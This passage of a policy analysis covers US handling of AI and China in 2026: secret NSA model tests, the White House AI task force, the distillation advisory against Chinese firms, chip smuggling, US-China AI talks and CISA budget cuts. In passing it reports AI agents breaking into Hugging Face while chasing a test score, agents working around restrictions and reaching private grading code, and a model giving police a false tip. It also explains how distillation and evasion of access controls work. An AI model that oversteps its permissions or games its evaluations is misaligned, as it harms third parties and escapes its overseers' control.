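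Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because if the government published its test, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign hackers could learn which skills American officials can detect. But the June order classified only the test and threshold, not the framework, which also covers confidentiality, intellectual property and the choice of partners. Publishing those terms would not help a hacker.

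Because the results of the NSA's tests are secret, the public also can't tell whether the tests convinced officials that AI was now a greater danger than Chinese hackers, or reassured them about AI.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump hosted AI executives and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with them. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, and an executive order that day directed agencies to use the term, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The accord is a set of voluntary commitments under which the industry would in effect police itself, according to Fortune.

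Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other named members were Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump told it to coordinate federal work on AI so that America would keep its lead and all Americans would benefit. He also wanted it to consult consumers, religious groups, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

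*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton would now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, which is unusual work for a spy chief. The June order had assigned no tasks to the director of national intelligence (DNI).

On 3 December the White House set the first firm deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

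These measures address unauthorised agent action more directly than anything in the June order. An auditor with access to a developer's records might notice that the developer's agents were working around restrictions. But companies are asked to find auditors within four weeks, a month before the standards exist, so the first audits will have little to measure against. The commitments are also voluntary, and they cover six companies but not the developers of Chinese open models.

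### Clayton's two jobs

Putting the DNI in charge looks like a decision to treat AI as a security threat. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI "almost certainly played a role" in the choice, because the DNI oversees the NSA and other intelligence agencies. He also calls the NSA the only federal agency able to attack top models in tests and cope with a sudden encryption crisis.

Another possible explanation is that Trump picked Clayton because he trusted him to handle large companies, and Clayton happened to be running the intelligence agencies. Clayton is a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, where outside auditors and internal controls are standard tools. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reported that the task force was concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly,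 and quoted praise for Clayton as "hyper-competent and a problem-solver". The task force's membership fits this explanation better than it fits a security body, since it includes a consumer-protection regulator and a personnel chief but no named member from the NSA, CISA or the FBI.

Clayton's public statements don't put AI above China either. At his confirmation hearing on 15 July, senators asked him for the top three threats to the country. AI was not among those he listed, which were terrorism, drug trafficking and cartels, and "lastly" the traditional adversaries, which he identified as Russia, China and Iran. Senator Mark Warner said he strongly disagreed that drug trafficking was a bigger threat than China or Russia, and Clayton quickly replied that he had not put the threats in order (Quaggin 2026, *Trump intel pick to play ‘helpful’ role in agreeing economic strategy*).

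His ranking closely resembled the one in the March threat assessment, so it probably reflected the administration's priorities more than any personal judgment about Beijing. He answered six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and he might answer differently now. At the same hearing, he said he could be "extremely helpful" in shaping economic strategy with China and that the two countries could still work together economically, which was much like what the rest of the administration was saying during the trade truce.

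In his reported comments on AI, Clayton has emphasized partnership more than danger. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the encryption weaknesses, he wrote that cooperation between the companies and the government was "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security".

It is hard to tell whether China gets less attention as a result, because the government does not publish how many intelligence staff work on China. A new task force at the White House need not move any of them. The CIA, the NSA and other agencies do most of that work, and they have their own directors. A more likely effect is that Clayton has less time for the intelligence agencies, since he now also has to deal with auditors, consumer groups and churches. That could hurt work on China, but it could equally hurt work on terrorism or Iran.

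The two jobs also create a conflict of interest. Clayton will be responsible for the next Annual Threat Assessment, which judges how dangerous AI is, while he leads the effort to keep America ahead in it. The assessment is due the day after the deadline for the companies' minimum standards. A severe judgment could suggest that his task force was failing, and a mild one could look like promotion of the industry. He has no such stake in what the assessment reports about Chinese hacking, although the president he serves has a trade truce to protect.

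## July to December 2026: China as a thief and rival in AI

On 21 July 2026, four former officials told the House Intelligence Committee about the danger Chinese spies posed to AI companies. The same day, OpenAI disclosed a different kind of danger when it said its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Over the next five months, American agencies accused Chinese firms of copying American models, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about smuggled chips, and officials argued against slowing AI down because China might take the lead. If these worries should be counted as concerns about China rather than about AI, then AI has risen less in the threat rankings than it seems.

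### Spies and the AI laboratories

The hearing covered the 25 years since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Stealing American research saves China the time and money it would have spent doing the research itself.

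In Defense One's report, none of the witnesses named a specific theft from an AI laboratory. The clearest public case is older. In April a former CIA officer told senators about a Google engineer who stole AI secrets for China and used them to build a company, according to Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’*. The engineer was presumably Linwei Ding, whom prosecutors charged in 2024. Gladstone AI warned in 2025 that the leading laboratories were "perilously vulnerable" to Chinese theft, according to Legis1, but weak defences don't show that anyone has taken a model. The intelligence agencies may know of cases they can't discuss.

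The witnesses' proposals were fairly general. Cilluffo wanted to "rethink counterintelligence", because private companies now hold many of the secrets that foreign spies want. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking the spies China places in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, expected AI to help detect human spies. He also wanted tougher action against chip smuggling and criticised the Trump administration for letting China buy better chips.

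Recent executive orders on quantum computing directed the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect American research from foreign spies. Defense One noted that the White House had asked security agencies to help safeguard advanced AI but had not set up an equivalent programme.

The fourth witness, Seth Jones, ranked the threats explicitly. In his prepared testimony, *25 Years After 9/11*, he wrote that China and its Communist Party "present the most serious threat to the United States". He mentioned that AI improves drones and propaganda. His ranking has no official authority, but it shows that a specialist in July 2026 could take AI seriously without listing it as a separate threat.

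### How distillation works

A spy who steals a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, gets the whole model. Distillation copies some of the model's abilities without a break-in, using only answers that any customer can get from it.

The copier first picks a skill, such as programming, and writes a very large number of questions that require it. Software sends these to the stronger model and saves the replies, preferably with the reasoning written out, because a worked solution teaches more than an answer alone. The copier then discards the bad replies and trains a weaker model on the rest. For each question, training adjusts the weaker model's weights to make it more likely to produce the saved reply, word by word. After enough examples, the weaker model can also answer similar questions that the copier never sent to the stronger model.

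Distilling another developer's model is cheap because that developer has already paid for the research and the failed experiments. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones for the same reason. But the copier learns only what appears in the model's answers to its questions. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of extracting American models on an industrial scale, but said the copies did not match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

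### The September accusation

American developers had already complained about this. OpenAI sent the House's China committee a memo in February 2026 accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of "distillation attacks", as Yusuf Mahmood told the committee in April. Google, Anthropic and xAI had made similar reports, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*.

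On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), naming six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said the firms had taken billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy and thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

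American developers bar users in China, so the firms allegedly went through intermediaries. Some used cloud providers or resellers that strip out information about the customer. Others used "transfer stations", grey-market services that relay requests from another location. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. If a developer blocked one route, software switched to another. MiniMax also tried to get Claude Code to identify as a MiniMax product.

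The agencies also said Moonshot trained Kimi K3, its leading model, partly on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and withdrew it for part of that month, and Kimi K3 was in use by August. If the agencies are right, Moonshot used a new American model's answers to train a competing model within about two months.

However, some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain why the advisory lists the newer models, but not why it dates the copying to before their release. The entry on Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download for free. The entries on DeepSeek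 and Moonshot list models and skills but don't explain how investigators traced the requests to either company.

These errors make the model-by-model lists less reliable than the central charge, which several competing developers had made separately. Those developers stand to benefit from the charge, because it suggests that cheap Chinese competitors owe their progress to copying. The agencies made the same argument when they called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading.

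The agencies advised developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and "subtly alter" their answers to suspected copiers to make the data less useful. But an honest customer suspected by mistake could also get worse answers without knowing it.

China rejected all of this the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, told the United States to stop its "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). She credited Chinese progress to self-reliance and said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times, 2026, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026,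 *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

The ministry has a point about the technique, which the American agencies themselves called legitimate and useful. The agencies object to hidden identities and broken terms of use, which is closer to a commercial dispute than to Volt Typhoon. Yet they put this complaint, which reflects a worry about who leads in AI, in a joint cybersecurity advisory, the same kind of document they had used in 2024 to warn that Chinese hackers were preparing to disrupt power and water.

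Despite the trade truce, the agencies named six Chinese companies in the September advisory, two weeks before President Xi Jinping's state visit. The administration had reportedly shelved sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security the previous December, and the March threat assessment left out the names of China's hacking campaigns. An advisory is a much milder step than sanctions, but it suggests the administration was more willing to offend Beijing over AI than over telecoms.

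### Smuggled chips and rented ones

A Chinese developer who distils a model still needs chips to train the copy. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about how those chips reach China. Huang said he regretted that "computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was his first acknowledgement of the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he insisted Nvidia had complied with export controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

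Senators described two ways around the controls. In the first, an intermediary in Southeast Asia buys servers and sends them on to China. In the second, a Chinese developer rents time on machines in a country such as Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. Customs officers can look for servers in shipments, but renting involves no shipment, so the data centre's owner has to find out who the customer really is. The Commerce Department tightened the rules on rented computing in mid-November.

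The committee was also interested in Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and in Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Senators from both parties asked about Jensen Huang's relationship with President Trump, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, questioned his credibility and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Jensen Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens, but it doesn't establish how much there is or whether anyone at Nvidia helped.

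The opening statements reveal more about how senators rank AI and China. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, treated the two as one subject, calling AI a race that China or the United States would win and saying that losing it was "not an option". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, separated them. "We need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence," she said, but added that whatever people thought about regulating AI, she had never met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. Both statements are in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Warren and Scott could agree on chips because they didn't first have to agree on whether AI is dangerous in itself.

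### Chinese models in American systems

Chinese models such as Kimi K3 were also winning American users by September, Chan reported, because some customers found them cheaper and more efficient. In April two House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had opened a joint investigation into the security risks of adopting Chinese models, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026).

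An American company that uses a Chinese developer's online service sends its data to that developer. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers does not, but the model could still write insecure code or behave badly in situations nobody tested. Those risks exist with any model from a developer the user can't question. Congress treats Chinese models as a special case because Beijing has power over the companies that make them.

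If Kimi K3 was distilled from Claude, American customers who choose it are getting some of an American model's abilities at a lower price. They may not be getting Claude's safeguards, because a developer copying Claude has no reason to ask it questions that would teach the new model to refuse. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, which lets criminals use any copied skills too.

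### Would slowing down help China?

Officials who oppose strict rules on AI usually mention China. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

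The argument depends on four assumptions: that the leader in AI will gain a large and lasting advantage, that the American lead is short, that safety rules would slow American developers but not Chinese ones, and that an unsafe American model is less dangerous than a Chinese lead. If all four are true, a delay of a few months could do more harm than good.

The third assumption is doubtful. China already requires AI services for the public to pass a government security review and register before launch, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). The United States has no such requirement. The Chinese reviews may focus more on political content than on hacking, but they also take time.

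Critics also reply that a lead matters little if China can copy it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American developers would stay nine months ahead if China had to work alone, but that Chinese firms can copy a new model three months after its release. The effective lead is then three months. If a developer takes two extra months to guard its model better, and this raises the copying time to six months, the lead doubles despite the delay. The example somewhat overstates the critics' case, because real copies fall short of the original. Part of the American lead therefore survives copying, and a delay would reduce that part.

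Poorly guarded models can also help China directly, so an American developer that rushes one out may be helping the competitor it wants to beat. The Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 used Claude. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude for what it called an "autonomous vulnerability research program" and had found several zero-day flaws in a major security product. Two of the operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

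This reply supports security more than it supports safety in general. Better access controls and customer screening make a model harder to steal or misuse. Testing whether an agent will work around its instructions does less to stop a Chinese spy, although a laboratory that can't keep its own agents out of its private grading code probably can't keep out a determined spy either. In September, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said he wanted to run "at speed" while keeping the technology from "our adversaries", according to Starks. He didn't explain which aim should give way when they conflict, and the administration has mostly protected speed.

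### What Beijing fears

A few days after the American accusation, China's spy chief, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin, wrote in the journal of China's internet regulator that two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, marked a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He warned of serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, Martin reports, but did not claim that anyone had used either model against it.

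Chen listed six risks from AI and put the political one first. He feared that hostile people would use AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply. The other five risks were hacking, espionage and data leaks, American technology controls and monopolies, the use of algorithms to govern society, and military uses. Like the American assessment in March, this list partly reflects the priorities of its author's government. An American official would be unlikely to put rumours first, and Chen did not discuss China's own hacking.

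Chen's fear of American models is reasonable, since the NSA was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Each government regards AI as more dangerous because the other has it. Chen's article therefore treats AI as adding to an existing threat from the United States, much as many American officials treat it as adding to one from China.

But Beijing also worries about AI that nobody controls. The day after Chen's article appeared, the internet regulator published a new version of its non-binding AI governance framework, which covers autonomous agents and lists "loss of control" as a core risk. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) quotes the investor Kevin Xu as saying that Chinese and US concerns about AI safety had "more similarities than differences".

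### What the talks produced

The shared concern led to talks, though they started modestly. To Vima reported that Trump and Xi agreed to discuss AI safety when they met in Beijing in May. But neither government's summary of the meeting mentioned AI or cyber issues, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) still thought the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising.

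Xi's visit to Washington in September produced more definite agreements. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which match closely except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces.

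The incident channel is the most interesting result because it makes sense even if neither government means any harm. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company while pursuing a test score, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would have good reason to suspect the NSA. A quick warning from Washington might keep Beijing from retaliating for an attack that nobody ordered.

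The warning would have to arrive in time, however, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that by mid-November neither government had made clear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent said beforehand that the two sides expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. That could be useful, but Washington keeps its own testing programme so secret that it won't publish the framework.

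At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to stay under human control while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself. This is broader than Biden and Xi's November 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Bessent's account also leaves "major" open to interpretation and does not cover hacking.

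The talks had done little to change the competition. Washington tightened its controls on AI chips that same week, three days before the leaders met. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### The AI agenda without China

A rough way to separate the two concerns is to ask which American measures would still have a purpose if China had no AI industry and no hackers.

| Federal measure or effort | Without China |
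|---|---|
| Limits on AI chips and rented computing | Little would remain |
| Warning about distillation | Would disappear |
| House inquiry into Chinese models | Would disappear |
| Protection of AI laboratories from spies | Would shrink, but Russia and others spy too |
| Tests of models' hacking ability | Would remain |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Would remain |
| Safety teams and outside auditors | Would remain |

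Perhaps half the agenda would remain without China. The events that most alarmed officials in 2026 did not depend on Chinese involvement. An American company built Mythos, and another American company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Criminals, Iran and Russia would still benefit from models that find software flaws, and developers would still need to control their agents.

The surviving half is the weaker one, however, because the safety teams, the auditors and early government access to new models all depend on companies' consent. In 2026 Washington mostly used export law to compel AI companies, and that law exists to keep technology from foreign adversaries. Even the June order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline relied partly on a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence.

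Competition with China also gives the US government a reason to limit AI regulation. Trump backed out of a stricter testing order in May because he didn't want to lose America's lead over China. Without that competition, he might have signed it, although he could still have objected that it would hold back American business.

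## Budgets and Congress: where money and attention went in 2025 and 2026

In March 2026 the intelligence agencies told Congress that China was the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks. In early April the White House asked Congress to cut CISA's budget by up to $707 million. The agency defends against every kind of attacker, so a government that feared either Chinese hackers or AI would have little reason to cut it.

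### CISA loses a third of its staff

CISA had nearly 3,400 employees and a budget of about $3 billion when President Trump returned to office. By November 2026 it had roughly 2,200 employees, a fall of about 35%, according to Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat (Newsroom America, *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages*, 2026). Most of the departures came in the first year, when DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, was pushing buyouts and layoffs across the government.

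*Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) puts the losses slightly lower, at nearly 1,000 people. Those who left included several senior officials, such as David Stern, the driving force behind a programme that warned organisations about ransomware. In August 2026 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine how the departures had affected CISA. The Democrats wrote that little was known about how the agency had replaced the lost knowledge.

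Most of these people had left before Anthropic announced Mythos, so AI can't be the reason the administration let them go. The threat from China can't be the reason either, since CISA had led the public warnings about Volt Typhoon.

### What the White House asked for and what Congress gave

For fiscal 2026, which began on 1 October 2025, the White House wanted to cut CISA's budget by $495 million, or about 16%. In June 2025 a House subcommittee accepted a cut of only $134 million, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Softens CISA Budget Cut to 4.6%*.

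In January 2026, House and Senate negotiators agreed on $2.6 billion for CISA. Their agreement would require the agency to keep enough staff to do the work the law assigns it, at least ten regional offices, and one cybersecurity adviser for each state and territory (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain 'sufficient' staffing levels*, 2026). It also included money to fill "critical" posts (Federal News Network, *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service*, 2026).

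An unrelated dispute then held up the money. Democrats wanted limits on how immigration officers make arrests, and Republicans refused. As a result, the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, went without regular funding from mid-February until 30 April. fedbudgetguy's *Homeland Security Appropriations* sets out the sequence. During those 11 weeks the intelligence agencies published their threat assessment and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but the department's regular funding did not resume until the two parties had dealt with immigration separately.

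The White House prepared its fiscal 2027 request before 2026 funding was settled, so officials compared it with the funding level in the last stopgap, a temporary law that keeps agencies running on roughly their old budgets. That probably explains why the request's figures for CISA disagree. CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026) found a cut of $707 million in one budget document and $361 million in another. A market analysis, GovWin IQ's *Department of Homeland Security FY 2027 Budget Request Highlights*, gives a cut of $386 million and a total of $2.5 billion.

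GovWin's percentages imply a stopgap level of about $2.9 billion. Subtracting $707 million leaves about $2.2 billion, close to the slightly more than $2 billion that CyberScoop found in the budget's appendix. But the January agreement had already lowered CISA's budget to $2.6 billion, so the proposed cut from that level was roughly $400 million to $600 million, or 15% to 23%. That is still a deep cut, but smaller than the widely quoted $707 million.

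The request would have removed as many as 766 full-time posts, which Axios described as another quarter of the staff. A quarter of the 2,200 people at CISA would be only 550, so the 766 was probably a quarter of about 3,000 authorised posts, many of them empty. If so, the White House was mostly proposing to abolish vacancies, which would have spared most of the remaining staff but made the earlier losses permanent.

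In June, House Republicans proposed $2.4 billion for CISA in fiscal 2027. Their fact sheet described the savings as "strategic reductions" to redundant or duplicative contracts and posts, according to CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*. Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee said in *Republican 2027 Homeland Security Funding Bill Falls Short* (2026) that the bill cut CISA by more than $250 million. Together, these figures imply a 2026 budget of about $2.65 billion, so the shutdown seems not to have changed the January figure. The committee approved the bill by 34 votes to 27 on 11 June, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Homeland Security Appropriations Act* (2026).

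The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not publish its own Homeland Security bill until 12 November, six weeks into the new fiscal year. By then the government was running on another stopgap, due to expire in December. The *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), proposed by House committee chair Tom Cole, would extend the stopgap to 19 March 2027. It would fund Congress itself, military construction and veterans' programs for the full year, but not Homeland Security. If it passes, CISA will go almost half the fiscal year without a settled budget.

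| Fiscal year | White House request for CISA | House version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | | | About $3 billion |
| 2026 | Cut of $495 million | $2.7 billion | $2.6 billion agreed in January 2026 |
| 2027 | Just over $2 billion or $2.5 billion, depending on the source | $2.4 billion | Stopgap funding, no final figure |

### Hiring again

Although the White House was asking for fewer posts at CISA, the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, set out a plan in March to hire more than 300 people. In June Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, told Congress that the agency needed 2,800 staff, and he promised to refill about 600 jobs. "We are about half-staffed from what we need to be," he said, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026). By his own target CISA had nearly 80% of the people it needed, so he was exaggerating the shortage, which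 is unusual for a secretary two months after the president's budget proposed cutting posts.

The hiring went slowly. In September Andersen had about 250 recruits waiting for security clearances. At a hearing in November, Walkinshaw asked Mullin how many fully trained employees CISA had, and Mullin could not give a number. Mullin said the agency had "not missed a mission", and Walkinshaw asked why it then needed hundreds more people.

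Congress is more likely than AI to have started the rehiring. Andersen's plan came two months after Congress told CISA to keep enough staff and a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Alarm about AI may have helped double the target between March and June. By September Andersen was calling AI a game changer and said infrastructure operators feared being "crushed and overwhelmed with vulnerabilities", though in the same interview he also blamed decades of bad government decisions and outdated technology.

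### Grievance or thrift?

In its 2027 budget, the White House justified the cut by accusing CISA of being "more focused on censorship than on protecting the nation's critical systems", according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026). This refers to the agency's former work on false information, especially about elections. CyberScoop noticed that the administration had reused the previous year's wording and proposed ending programmes that CISA had already closed.

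Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said that in 2023 CISA was spending $2 million on countering information operations. That is less than 0.3% of the $707 million cut, so even if every complaint about the programme were fair, ending it would not explain the rest of the cut.

The president's dislike of the agency is one possible explanation, and the vacancy at the top supports it. CISA's last nominee for director withdrew in April 2026. Mullin said in June that a replacement was coming, but none had appeared by November. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who had criticised the March threat assessment for hedging, said his gut reaction was that there was "just no appetite" at the White House to mention CISA to the president (Starks, 2026, *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*).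 Congress was not the obstacle, as the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee said he would gladly support Andersen, and Thompson also praised Andersen.

The proposed cut to CISA may also reflect a general effort to save money. The White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline* (2026) proposed cutting non-defence spending by $73 billion, or 10%. CISA would have lost 13% by GovWin's figures, not much more than average, but about a quarter by the $707 million figure. The grievance therefore explains the language and the vacant director's post better than the size of the cut, and how much of the cut it explains depends on which budget document is right.

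The administration also wanted to close the CISA office that deals with outside partners. That would have made it harder for CISA to protect critical infrastructure, because private companies and local governments run most of it. This weakens the one serious argument for the cut, which is that CISA should concentrate on federal networks and critical infrastructure, as the White House said, and leave the rest to others.

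### Paying for AI and paying for protection from it

The administration was more generous to AI itself. For 2027, it proposed maintaining research funding for AI and quantum computing and giving the Energy Department $1.2 billion for AI, partly for seven supercomputers at two national laboratories. It also requested $130 million for automation and AI to speed up veterans' benefit claims. All of this would pay for developing and using AI, which fits the White House's emphasis on leading the world in the technology.

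Money to protect people from AI is much harder to find. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for its new clearinghouse for software flaws. The budget did propose $15.2 million more for a Treasury office that works on sanctions, illicit finance and cyber capabilities. Sanctions are one way to punish state hackers, so the administration was requesting more money for a tool it had reportedly decided not to use against China over Salt Typhoon.

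The Commerce Department's AI testing centre belongs to NIST, which faced a cut of $993 million. The White House justified the cut by complaining about climate-related teaching materials, and it also wanted to end a NIST programme meant to make American manufacturers more competitive. Its reported reasons didn't involve AI testing, and Government Executive's breakdown doesn't show what would have happened to the centre. Still, if the administration had seen dangerous AI models as its most urgent problem, it would probably have said that it was protecting the people who test them.

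The amounts at the Pentagon are far larger. The White House's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027* requests $1.5 trillion for national defence, an increase of 44%. The Senate's version of the main defence bill would give the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies nearly $1.1 trillion. The overview in *Defense, 2027*, from the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republicans, lists nine areas of investment, including munitions, shipbuilding, space and alliances, but not hacking or AI. The bill does add $3 billion for a Pentagon group that works on autonomous drones, and some of that would presumably pay for AI.

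The figures below come from different stages of the budget, and some overlap, so they can't simply be added up.

| Item for fiscal 2027 | Amount | Stage | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department AI | $1.2 billion | Request | Using AI |
| AI and automation for veterans' claims | $130 million | Request | Using AI |
| Pentagon group for autonomous drones | $3 billion extra | Senate bill | Weapons, some using AI |
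| Cybersecurity at civilian agencies | $12.2 billion | Request | Defence against all hackers |
| CISA | $2.4 billion | House bill | Defence against all hackers |
| Commerce's export-control bureau | $414.2 million | Senate bill | Keeping technology from adversaries |
| Security cooperation with Taiwan and the Philippines | $1 billion | Senate bill | Mainly deterring China |
| Coast Guard in the Indo-Pacific | $135 million | House bill | Countering China |
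| Critical hires at CISA | $31 million | House bill | Countering adversaries "such as China" |

Several budget lines name China or plainly concern it, and several fund AI, but none is specifically for protection against AI. The government may still spend money on such protection, because CISA's analysts will handle a flaw discovered by an AI model like any other, and the accounts won't list that work separately.

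State and local governments were in the weakest position. In a survey released in April 2026, 47% of state security chiefs lacked confidence that they could fend off AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Some rural districts have no security staff, and the person who runs the computers may also be the school nurse. These districts could not make good use of a model like Mythos, because someone would have to repair the flaws it finds. A federal grant programme had given states and localities $1 billion for security projects, and in May Congress was considering whether to renew it. The White House had just called CISA's own state and local programmes "duplicative".

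### What the secret budget hides

The 2027 request would have cut civilian agencies' cybersecurity funding by 1.8%, from about $12.5 billion to $12.2 billion. GovWin IQ's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* suggests restraint, greater efficiency, or a transfer of some work to classified programmes as possible reasons, without favouring any of them.

If work did move to classified programmes, the published figures would understate spending on it. In 2026 the White House gave the NSA the job of deciding which AI models are good enough at hacking to be a concern. The government publishes overall totals for intelligence spending, but not what the NSA receives or how much of that it spends on China or AI. Outsiders can therefore see that CISA is losing money, but not whether the NSA is gaining it.

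If the NSA moved 200 analysts from studying Chinese networks to testing AI models, that would be the displacement people have been looking for, but no public budget would show it. A public budget also would not show whether the analysts had kept studying Chinese networks and were using the new models to do it faster.

Some important spending is public, however. A small town's water department depends on CISA's advisers, federal grants and its own ratepayers. For the organisations that Volt Typhoon and the suspected Iranian hackers entered, the public budget is a fairly good guide to how much federal help they can expect.

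### The June hearing

Congress has given these threats attention more readily than money. Days after Trump signed the June order, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on AI and cyber attacks. Google's Sandra Joyce described the first known zero-day exploit that criminals had developed with AI. She also told members that attackers were using autonomous agents to move through networks and were exploiting flaws "faster than we can patch", according to *AI Cyber Risks, China Concerns Dominate US Hearing*.

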